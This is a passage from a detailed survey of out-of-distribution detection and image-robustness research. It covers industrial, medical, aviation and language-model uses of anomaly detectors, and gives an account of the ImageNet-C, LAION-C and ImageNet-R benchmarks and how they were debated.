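Before building it, they compared 19 detectors on the laboratory's own photographs of shiny metal parts, 1,130 of good parts and 94 of defective ones. They scored each detector by macro F1, which balances missed defects against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. No detector did well on every group of photographs. PatchCore, a popular industrial method, scored 0.82 on two groups and 0.50 on a third that differed in colour. CFlow's score fell from 0.86 to 0.17.

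Some of the problems came from the training images. Szklarzewski and colleagues removed images of supposedly good parts that at least six of the detectors flagged, then trained again. PatchCore's score on its worst group rose from 0.50 to 0.76. But CFlow's score on another group fell from 0.72 to 0.31, so the researchers recommend that experts review such images instead of just deleting them.

Most of the 19 detectors come from a separate line of industrial research, which has its own standard benchmark, MVTec AD. PatchCore is typical. *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026) explains that it stores features from small regions of defect-free images and scores a new image by how far its regions are from the nearest stored ones. This resembles the Mahalanobis detector, but PatchCore needs no classes and can locate the anomaly in an image.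 The use of distance in both is also poor evidence that PatchCore was derived from the Mahalanobis detector, since the Mahalanobis distance dates from the 1930s.

Two of the 19 detectors date from before 2020. DFM is based on a 2019 paper about out-of-distribution detection, and GANomaly was published in 2018. When the researchers pooled all the photographs, DFM came 13th and GANomaly 17th.

GANomaly has a more successful descendant in the pharmaceutical industry. Ferrari and colleagues built a detector for Bonfiglioli Engineering, whose machines inspect strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials at the end of a production line. The detector works in four steps:

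1. The software cuts each photograph into patches, four for every vial.
2. A network compresses each patch to 64 numbers and tries to rebuild the picture from them. It trained only on good vials, so it is bad at rebuilding defects. It turned one burn mark into a bubble, which is common in good vials.
3. The anomaly score is 1 − SSIM, where SSIM measures how similar the original and rebuilt pictures are.
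4. If one patch scores above its threshold, the whole product counts as a reject, and the operator sees a heatmap of the suspicious area.

The detector was correct about 96% of the time on a customer's test kit of 141 defective and 120 good products. The customer counted a result as correct only if at least seven of ten inspections agreed on it. The team built the detector into the machine's control software and made it fast enough to run in the half second between photographs. But the published figures come from the test kit, so they don't show how the detector performs in daily production.

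Ferrari and colleagues call defects "out-of-distribution", but they cite neither the softmax baseline nor ODIN. Their method comes from autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild their inputs) and generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to generate data that another misclassifies as real. The system builds on GANomaly, so it is part of the legacy of anomaly detection work if that work includes everyone's research from 2016 to 2019. If the term means only the group around *Concrete Problems*, the system is evidence that factories got useful detectors from other researchers.

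*A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) applies a control chart, a statistical tool that factories have used since the 1920s, to measurements from finished Ford transmissions. The method computes a statistic for each step of the final test and flags values above a limit. The paper compares it with a model Ford already had for finding abnormal transmissions, so the company clearly uses some detector. The paper tests the new method in a case study on company data, and an expert judged that some of the units it flagged were not worth flagging.

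The 2016 to 2019 detectors appear in factory research. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (Sergin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the softmax baseline, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector to photographs of hot-rolled steel. The plant's 14 kinds of defect fall into families, such as cracks and chip marks. The researchers taught the classifier these families and flagged images whose probabilities did not fit this grouping. They ruled out Outlier Exposure because it needs examples of abnormal images, which a plant does not have for a new fault. The work was an experiment on real photographs, and the system was not installed in the plant.

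Newer models may also do part of this work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that solders electric motors in a factory. The paper's example monitoring system combines image matching, a classifier trained to recognise bad solder joints, and Kimi-K2.5, a general-purpose AI model that works from written instructions. People still check the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes.

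### Medical imaging

Hospitals can use detectors to catch wrong images that get into their systems. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of software that examines photographs of the retina. If someone sends it a picture of the outside of the eye, or even a chest X-ray, it will still produce a diagnosis unless something checks the image first. The study also examines whether the task needs deep learning, since medical devices produce very uniform images. If simple methods can keep out chest X-rays, hospitals have less reason to use the elaborate detectors of 2018.

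*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a tool with a clinical interface and a two-stage check that each image is a brain MRI scan. The check made one mistake on 100 images, but half were brain MRI scans and the rest were images such as photographs and X-rays, which are easy to tell from brain scans. The test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which are more likely to be submitted by mistake in a hospital and are harder to catch.

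*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 detectors that work on already trained classifiers, testing them on images of tissue samples, endoscopy images and brain scans. It found that the best detectors on ordinary photographs are likely to be poor choices for medical images, so a hospital can't rely on the rankings that grew out of the 2016 paper. *CHILD* (2026) involves a human in detection, and its conclusion describes the method as "a practical step" towards safer medical AI.

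All of this is research on medical images. No public evidence has turned up that a hospital relies on one of the early detectors in routine care, though a manufacturer could easily include one in a scanner or a diagnostic program without announcing it.

### Aviation and driving

Aviation has the most explicit official text. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published guidance on machine learning in March 2024 that sets out what a company seeking approval should show. Much of it concerns the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Several of its objectives amount to a specification for a detector:

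- The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, in both their range and their distribution.
- It should indicate how confident it is in its output, and monitor whether that confidence stays at an acceptable level.
- It should record the results of this monitoring.
- Users should get timely information about unsafe conditions, and their training should include what to do about them.

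Monitoring the distribution of inputs is meant to catch cases that simple range limits miss. Suppose a landing camera is approved for altitudes up to 300 metres and for both sunshine and rain. A range limit catches a flight at 400 metres, but not a combination of low sun and wet runway that was absent from training, because each condition is allowed on its own.

The guidance also separates two tasks that Hendrycks and Gimpel handled with a single score. A company could use a softmax probability to help meet the confidence objective if it showed that the number was reliable. The same probability might not meet the objective about inputs, because Li and colleagues showed that a classifier can assign high confidence to kinds of things that were not in its training data. EASA does not prescribe a score for either objective in these passages.

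The research field has influenced the vocabulary of aviation guidance. *CoDANN II*, a 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, opens its chapter on safety assessment with out-of-distribution inputs and returns to them in a case study on spotting other aircraft by camera. But engineers set operating limits for aircraft long before 2016, and they would have wanted a way to enforce them for neural networks in any case. So the guidance probably did not depend on the research for more than its terms.

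It is also not yet law. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a new version of its guidance in June 2026. ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists the aviation industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 as planned for the end of 2026.

Engineers can already build the kind of monitor that the guidance describes. MathWorks' *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System* generates code for both a network that finds runway signs in images and an out-of-distribution detector that monitors the network while it runs. The example is a demonstration for customers, not a certified aircraft system.

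Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which ELISA lists under safety and artificial intelligence. Its existence is not evidence of what a car's computer calculates, and neither is the aviation guidance. The street-scene benchmark CAOS shows that researchers were considering driving by 2019, but it remains unclear which detectors carmakers use, if any.

### Language models: confidence and safety classifiers

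A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a softmax probability to every token in its vocabulary, as an image classifier does to its classes. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, the probability of that letter can be used like the softmax baseline. When the probability falls below a set threshold, a program can make the model decline to answer or pass the question to a person.

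Answers of different lengths are hard to compare. Suppose one answer has three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 95%, and another has ten tokens at 95% each. Multiplying the probabilities gives 68% for the short answer and 60% for the long one, so the short answer looks safer. Taking the geometric mean per token gives 88% and 95%, which reverses the order. A model may also put nearly all its probability on Canberra as the capital of Australia but split it between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so a low score can reflect wording rather than uncertainty about the fact. A model can also repeat a common mistake with high confidence.

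This method predicts errors, the first of the two tasks in the 2016 paper. It does not detect unusual inputs, since familiar questions can be hard and strange ones easy. It is also doubtful that the method came from that paper, although the formula is nearly the same. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow had already worked out when a machine that reads characters should refuse to decide, and his rule also depended on the highest probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel made the idea a standard baseline for neural networks, but somebody would very likely have applied it to language models without them. It is also unclear how widely AI companies use it in their products.

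Safety classifiers do a different job. To build one, developers collect requests or answers that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and train a model to tell them apart. An activation probe is a small version of the same thing. It takes the numbers inside a language model, *h*, and computes a score:

score = w · h + b

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the labelled examples. The Mahalanobis detector also uses numbers from inside a network, but it learns only from normal inputs.

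Whether a request is harmful is separate from whether it is unusual. A fluent question about making a nerve agent may resemble thousands of chemistry questions, so an anomaly detector could let it through, though a safety classifier should catch it. An anomaly detector might also flag a poem about beetles in a rare dialect because it is unlike almost everything in the training data, but a safety classifier should ignore it.

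The oracle that Li and colleagues used to estimate the limits of detectors was a probe of this kind. Developers of safety classifiers can train on labelled examples because they already know what they want to catch. A company that screens requests with a safety classifier is therefore not a counterexample to the claim about anomaly detectors, however well the classifier works. Outlier Exposure falls between safety classifiers and anomaly detectors, since it trains on some kinds of outlier but is supposed to catch others too.

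### Use and descent by setting

| Setting | Method | Grade of use | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATLAB library | Highest softmax probability | Sold as a feature, no customer named | Direct, from the 2016 baseline |
| HALCON factory software | Unpublished score | Sold as a feature, no customer named | Unknown |
| Metal parts at Los Alamos | Heatmaps from industrial detectors | Initial operational testing, inspectors decide | Mostly separate industrial research |
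| Plastic vials | 1 − SSIM | Built into machine software, figures from a test kit | Autoencoders and GANomaly (2018) |
| Ford transmissions | Control chart | Case study on company data | Older statistics |
| Hot-rolled steel | Variants of softmax, ODIN and Mahalanobis | Experiment on plant images | Direct |
| Medical imaging | Many detectors | Research, no routine hospital use documented | Partly direct |
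| Aviation | No score prescribed | Official guidance, rules proposed | Shared terms, no particular detector |
| Driving | Open | Open | Open |
| Language models, abstention | Token probabilities | Open | Nearly the same formula, older idea |
| Language models, safety classifiers | Training on labelled harmful examples | Not an anomaly detector | Separate |

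## ImageNet-C: a test with corrupted images

Researchers publish their benchmark scores, so it is easier to find out whether a benchmark is still used than whether a detector runs in a hospital. ImageNet-C, the oldest of the three benchmarks in the claim, is clearly still used. Papers from every month between July and October 2026 test models on it or on one of its smaller copies. Its connection to anomaly detection is much less clear.

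### How Hendrycks and Dietterich built it

Hendrycks and Dietterich started with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers use to check a model after training. They wrote software that damages each photograph in 15 ways:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (common in low light), shot noise and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
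- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions and the benchmark has 3.75 million images. The mildest damage can be hard to notice, while the strongest almost hides the object. Where possible, the damage also varies between photographs. For example, each photograph gets a different fog pattern. The right answer is always the photograph's original label.

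A team could get a good score by training its model on the same 15 corruptions used in the test. But the model might not do well on other corruptions, since earlier experiments had found that training a network on one kind of blur did not prepare it for others. Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on the test corruptions in their 2018 draft, but in the 2019 version they only discouraged it and asked researchers to disclose it. They also supplied four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for developing methods.

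### Corruption error

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, the network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet competition made deep learning popular. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

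CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) ÷ Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model that makes few mistakes on clean photographs will tend to make fewer on damaged ones too, even if the damage hurts it just as much. The relative corruption error counts only the increase:

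relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] ÷ Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The average of these over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Suppose AlexNet and a newer model make these errors on foggy photographs (all invented):

| Model | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 96% | 400 |
| Newer model | 24% | 40% | 48% | 56% | 68% | 88% | 300 |

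The newer model's corruption error is 300 ÷ 400, or 75%, a clear improvement. The relative score subtracts each model's clean error five times from its sum before dividing. That leaves 300 − 120 = 180 for the newer model and 400 − 220 = 180 for AlexNet. The relative corruption error is therefore 100%, which means that fog adds as many errors to the newer model as to AlexNet.

### More accurate, but not clearly more robust

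Real networks gave much the same result. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean photographs and ResNet-50 23.9%. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7, against 100 for AlexNet, but its relative mCE was slightly higher, at 105.0 against 100. The average error over all corruptions and severities works out at about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50, so corruption added roughly 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error and 37 to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted photographs because it was already better on clean ones, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed.

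This conclusion depends on measuring the loss of accuracy in percentage points. AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean photographs correctly and about 21% of corrupted ones, so it kept 37% of its accuracy. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to about 39% and kept 51%. Measured by the share of accuracy kept, ResNet-50 was considerably more robust. Percentage points are a reasonable choice, but a network that starts with higher accuracy can lose more of them.

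The finding did not apply to every network of the time either. DenseNet-121 had a higher error rate on clean photographs (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. Cases like DenseNet-121 are the best argument for the benchmark, since a comparison on clean photographs would have ranked it below ResNet-50. The researchers also tried running a standard noise-removal filter on the images first, but this raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also smoothed away detail in images without noise.

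The 2019 paper introduced a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, for much smaller changes. Each item is a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, a photograph slowly brightens, tilts or slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the chance that a model gives two neighbouring frames different labels, and dividing it by AlexNet's gives the flip rate. A small ResNet had a flip probability of 15.6% when the photographs gradually changed in scale. A model that gives every frame in a sequence the same wrong label gets a perfect score, so ImageNet-P results have to be read alongside accuracy.

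### Its connection to anomaly detection

ImageNet-C's strongest link to earlier anomaly detection work is the people involved in both. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote the Outlier Exposure paper with Mazeika in the same year as the first ImageNet-C draft. In the ImageNet-C paper, they thank Gimpel, Mazeika and Basart for suggestions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, supported the ImageNet-C work with a grant. The 2016 detection paper had also tested models on distorted inputs, including noisy speech.

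But Hendrycks and Dietterich kept their subject apart from "unknown unknowns", which they listed among the topics that already had plenty of attention. The earlier work they described came from other areas. Speech researchers had shared noisy test recordings since at least 2000. In 2017 other groups used noise to fool Google's image recognition service, compared people with networks on distorted photographs, and released damaged pictures of traffic signs. With so many people doing similar work, somebody would probably have published a standard set of corrupted photographs within a few years, even if nobody had worked on anomaly detectors. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the first one, a large set with fixed severity levels and a single score.

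The 2018 draft came closer to anomaly detection. It paired ImageNet-C with Icons-50, a collection of 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. In one test, Hendrycks and Dietterich left some subtypes, such as ducks, out of the training data but kept other birds. An anomaly detector might flag a duck as unfamiliar, but in this test the correct answer was "bird". Three networks classified only 57.5% to 60.0% of such icons correctly.

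In another Icons-50 test, networks trained on icons in every drawing style except Microsoft's classified between 48.5% and 58.3% of Microsoft's icons correctly. They scored at least 97% on new versions of icons in familiar styles, so a lack of training data could not explain the failure. ImageNet-P replaced Icons-50 in the 2019 version of the paper, though an appendix kept a test of unfamiliar subtypes, using photographs instead of icons. ImageNet-R tested style again in 2020.

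### Training methods aimed at the benchmark

Once there was a score, researchers began to improve it. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a way of preparing the training photographs:

1. Starting from the original photograph, apply one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colours. Do this three times.
2. Blend the three results with random weights.
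3. Blend that mixture with the original photograph.
4. Make two such images and train the network to give them nearly the same probabilities as the original.

The training loss is

loss = (usual loss on the original) + λ · JS(p_original; p_mix1; p_mix2)

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three sets of probabilities are identical. Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes to contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and its flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2% to 37.4%. (The same kind of network had an mCE of 76.7 in the 2019 paper, so differences in ordinary training matter too.)

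AugMix is closer to the original safety agenda than ImageNet-C is. It cites the softmax baseline in its introduction and suggests that models would be less fragile if they could detect their likely errors. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10, AugMix reduced the average calibration error of four networks from 23.0% to 8.5%. *Concrete Problems* had proposed a similar goal for speech recognisers in 2016.

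Leaving out the exact corruptions was not enough to make the test fair, however. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, pointed out that overlaying shifted copies of a photograph produces something very like motion blur. Networks trained on such images did better on motion blur, although nobody had shown them any. To measure this kind of resemblance, the researchers compared how training operations and corruptions change a network's features:

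distance = minₐ ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here f(a) is the average change in features that a training operation causes, and f(c) is the change that a corruption causes. Because the distance is a minimum, a few operations similar to the corruption are enough to make it short, even among many different ones. Across 512 combinations of training operations, a shorter distance was associated with a lower error for most corruptions.

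They then built ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar") from ten corruptions that were as unlike the originals as possible but equally hard for an ordinary network. Among them were checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. These are the error rates of ResNet-50 networks with different training:

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
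| Patch Gaussian (noise added to square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, another augmentation method | 41.0% | 48.3% |

On ImageNet-C, AugMix and Patch Gaussian had nearly equal advantages over standard training, at 8.9 and 8.8 points. On the new corruptions, AugMix's advantage fell to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's to 1.1. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C was therefore real, but its scores could not show whether an improvement was broad or narrow. Mintun and colleagues recommended reserving a separate set of corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions from 2019 were unsuitable because they are too similar to the original 15.

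### Test-time adaptation

Much of the benchmark's current use comes from test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model as it processes unlabelled test images. An early version, *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), trains the model on each test image before the model classifies it, using a task that needs no human label. This is meant to let the model adapt to a change in conditions as it happens, without anyone having to anticipate it.

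A simpler method uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales the numbers passing through each layer using averages and spreads recorded during training. Fog or noise shifts the numbers, so the recorded values no longer fit. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) describes how to estimate new values from the corrupted images and combine them with the old ones. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) reached a similar result independently.

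*Tent* (2020) adds a further step, which is to make the model's predictions more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(class) · log p(class)

If a model gives cat and dog 50% each, the entropy H is 0.69. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. Tent adjusts a small part of the network to lower H on the incoming images. It is designed to remove the low confidence that the softmax baseline uses as a warning. This works when the model's first guess is usually right, but it can also make the model more confident in a wrong guess. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) examines each corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately, because an average can hide the conditions in which adaptation does damage.

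In the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a ResNet-50 without adaptation misclassifies 82.0% of ImageNet-C images at the highest severity, and the best reported method reduces this to 54.8%. Other researchers have made the test conditions more realistic. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeats the sequence of corruptions 20 times to test whether a model that keeps adapting eventually gets worse. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) includes tests with mixed corruptions, a changing balance of classes, or only one image at a time.

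These researchers use the same images but test models differently. *SPeaR* (2026) and *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) report results only at severity 5, as is common, whereas calculating an mCE requires all five severities. The original test also measured how well a fixed model handles corruptions it hasn't seen before, while an adapting model learns from the corrupted images. One experiment in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) reverses the 2019 arrangement by training on the 15 standard corruptions and testing on the four extra ones. By Mintun and colleagues' reasoning, this is a fairly easy test because the two sets are so similar.

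### Copies and other uses

The corruptions are generated by software, so anyone can apply them to other images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C and smaller versions of ImageNet-C, and by 2019 another group had adapted the code for object detection in self-driving cars. Hendrycks and Dietterich had warned in their 2018 draft that results on tiny images, like those in CIFAR, did not predict robustness on larger ones. CIFAR-10-C became a standard test anyway, probably because it takes little compute to run.

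Three studies from 2026 use the corruptions for quite different purposes:

- Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine kinds of corruption to CLIP and to Meta's DINOv2. They measured how far each one moved the list of numbers with which the model represents an image. They judged the models generally not robust, and frosted-glass blur cut the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%.
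- Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, tested ways of removing a concept from a model's representation of an image. ImageNet-C suits this because every damaged photograph has a clean original, which shows what the result should be after a successful removal.
- Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained simple classifiers on the features of clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. As the corruption got worse, the most useful features tended to come from earlier layers of the network.

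None of these studies ranks models by mCE. ImageNet-C's creators had hoped it would give researchers a common way to compare models, but many now use it as a convenient source of corrupted images.

### Models that have already seen the corruptions

The most serious objection to ImageNet-C today is that its corruptions may no longer be new to the models it tests. In 2018 a typical network learned from ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, so heavy noise or blur was unfamiliar to it. Many later models learned from hundreds of millions of web images, which include blurred, foggy and badly compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for such models. A high score may therefore mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar corruptions, or only that it saw similar ones in training.

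They offer three pieces of evidence. They easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. On a standard measure of the difference between two image collections, LAION scored about 40 against ImageNet-C and about 70 against their own new test. Models also did much worse on the new test. This last point is the weakest, because an object that is mostly hidden is hard to recognise even if the covering is familiar. None of the three shows how much of a model's score on ImageNet-C comes from earlier exposure to similar corruptions.

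The new test, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web, each at five strengths. Li and colleagues reduced the task to 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people could take it too. In a dark room, 19 students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. Guessing would give about 6%. The table compares the best of the listed models on each distortion with the best human:

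| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Best model | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | Regions and colours shift sideways | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent strokes replace the picture | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, squares and stars cover it | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Small pieces of other photographs cover it | 53.4% | 35.7% |
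| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter and darker | 98.6% | 63.4% |

The best models of 2025 did better than people on these stranger images, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the classifiers of their time "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images. The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human results averaged 55.2%, and the average for all participants was 47.0%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

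The models probably did not achieve these results by seeing as people do. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use what remains of the background. The models' mistakes also overlapped only modestly with people's. To check that the images still contained enough information, the researchers trained one model on the new distortions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had discouraged. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so LAION-C would also lose its value if developers trained on it.

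ImageNet-C is still useful even if a model saw similar corruptions in training, because an engineer who needs a camera system to work in fog cares how well it does in fog either way. Some scores are also still far from perfect. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 36.08% accuracy on ImageNet-C for an adapted CLIP model, up from about 24.5% without adaptation.

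ImageNet-C and LAION-C also rank models more similarly than one might expect from the argument for replacing ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both. ImageNet-C still measures how a model copes with unfamiliar damage, as designed, if the model was trained only on ImageNet, because researchers can check what was in the training set, which they usually can't do for a model trained on the open web.

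## ImageNet-R and the tests with natural images

ImageNet-C uses software to simulate damage to images, and a network that copes with simulated fog may still fail on a photograph of real fog. In 2020 researchers disagreed about how far gains in robustness to simulated damage carry over to unaltered images, and one side used ImageNet-R as evidence.

### Building ImageNet-R

ImageNet's makers had told their annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". Hendrycks and colleagues instead searched Flickr for ImageNet classes together with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk picked out the images that really showed, say, a cartoon lighthouse, and graduate students then removed wrong labels and pictures of several things at once. This left 30,000 images in 200 classes.

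ImageNet-R uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly because people paint some objects, such as strawberries, more often than others, such as radiators. The classes were also chosen so that every error would be a clear mistake. Few people could tell an embroidered Norwich terrier from an embroidered Norfolk terrier, so it would mean little if a model confused them.

The test mainly separates shape from texture. A plush leopard has roughly the outline of a leopard, but its surface is felt instead of fur. Other researchers had argued in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, and such networks should do badly on renditions. The separation is imperfect, because a cartoonist also changes an animal's colours and proportions.

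### Results in 2020

The table gives error rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes and on the renditions, with the worst result on renditions first. Every row is for ResNet-50 except the one marked ResNet-152.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Ten times more labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
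| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 51.8 |
| Standard, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| Textures from paintings | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 50.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

This paper introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training photograph through a randomly damaged version of a network that normally compresses or sharpens images. The damage can include setting some of the network's weights to zero or reversing their signs. The photograph comes out distorted but recognisable, and the classifier trains on both the original and the distorted version. Combined with AugMix, DeepAugment reduced error on renditions by 10.7 percentage points.

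Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network, produced the smallest gap but the highest error rate. It narrowed the gap mostly by making the network worse at ordinary photographs, so the gap alone is a poor measure of progress.

The ten times more labelled images came from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, and they hardly helped. But a bigger network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures got only 24.2% of renditions wrong, against 57.5% for the same network without that training. Hendrycks and colleagues put this result in an appendix and warned that Instagram is full of drawings and toys, so the renditions may have been familiar to the network. That warning was fair, but they also advertise that their augmentations beat a model trained on 1,000 times more labelled data, which is true on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R,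 the same network with both augmentations got 47.9% wrong, about twice the error rate of the Instagram model.

### The dispute over synthetic tests

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argued the other side in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as corruptions, and others used unaltered images, such as new photographs or neighbouring video frames.

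Their main complaint was that researchers confused robustness with accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich had tried to separate the two with ImageNet-C's relative error. Taori and colleagues instead plotted the accuracy of 78 standard models on ordinary and on shifted images, and fitted a line to the points (after rescaling each accuracy *a* to log(a / (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%). The line gives β, the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

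effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Suppose standard models that score 76% on ordinary photographs score 64% on a shifted set, and those that score 80% score 69% (invented figures). A new training method raises a model from 76% to 80% on ordinary photographs and from 64% to 70% on the shifted set. Of the 6 points gained on the shifted set, 5 are what a standard model would gain by reaching 80% on ordinary photographs, so the effective robustness is 1 point.

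By this measure, methods that helped with corruptions helped little with natural changes. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, a new set of ordinary photographs, and found a correlation of only 0.24. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, but the best such model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

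An early draft of their paper appeared in late 2019, and Hendrycks and colleagues replied to it. Augmentation helped on ImageNet-R, which contains real objects made by real people, and this contradicts the idea that augmentation cannot help with natural changes. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to check ImageNet-C's simulated blur, and found that the methods that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur.

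With DeepAugment and AugMix together, ResNet-50's average error on four kinds of simulated blur fell from 65% to 45%, while its error on the real blurry photographs fell from 58.7% to 51.7%. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed, so better general accuracy cannot explain either gain. The improvement on real blur was only about a third as large as the improvement on simulated blur, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its findings as a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

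Augmentation helped little in two other tests in the same paper. One used shopfronts from Google Street View, which models had to sort into 20 kinds of business. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27.2% of those from North America and 56.7% of those from France, and AugMix reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%. The other test varied the size, angle and visibility of clothes in photographs, and no method did much better than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

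The final version of the opposing paper, from July 2020, has an appendix that adds ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to the comparison. It reports that ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has 10.2 points of effective robustness on renditions, but none on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions. The two groups had personal ties. Both worked largely at Berkeley, and Taori and colleagues thank Steinhardt and Justin Gilmer, two co-authors of the ImageNet-R paper, for helpful conversations.

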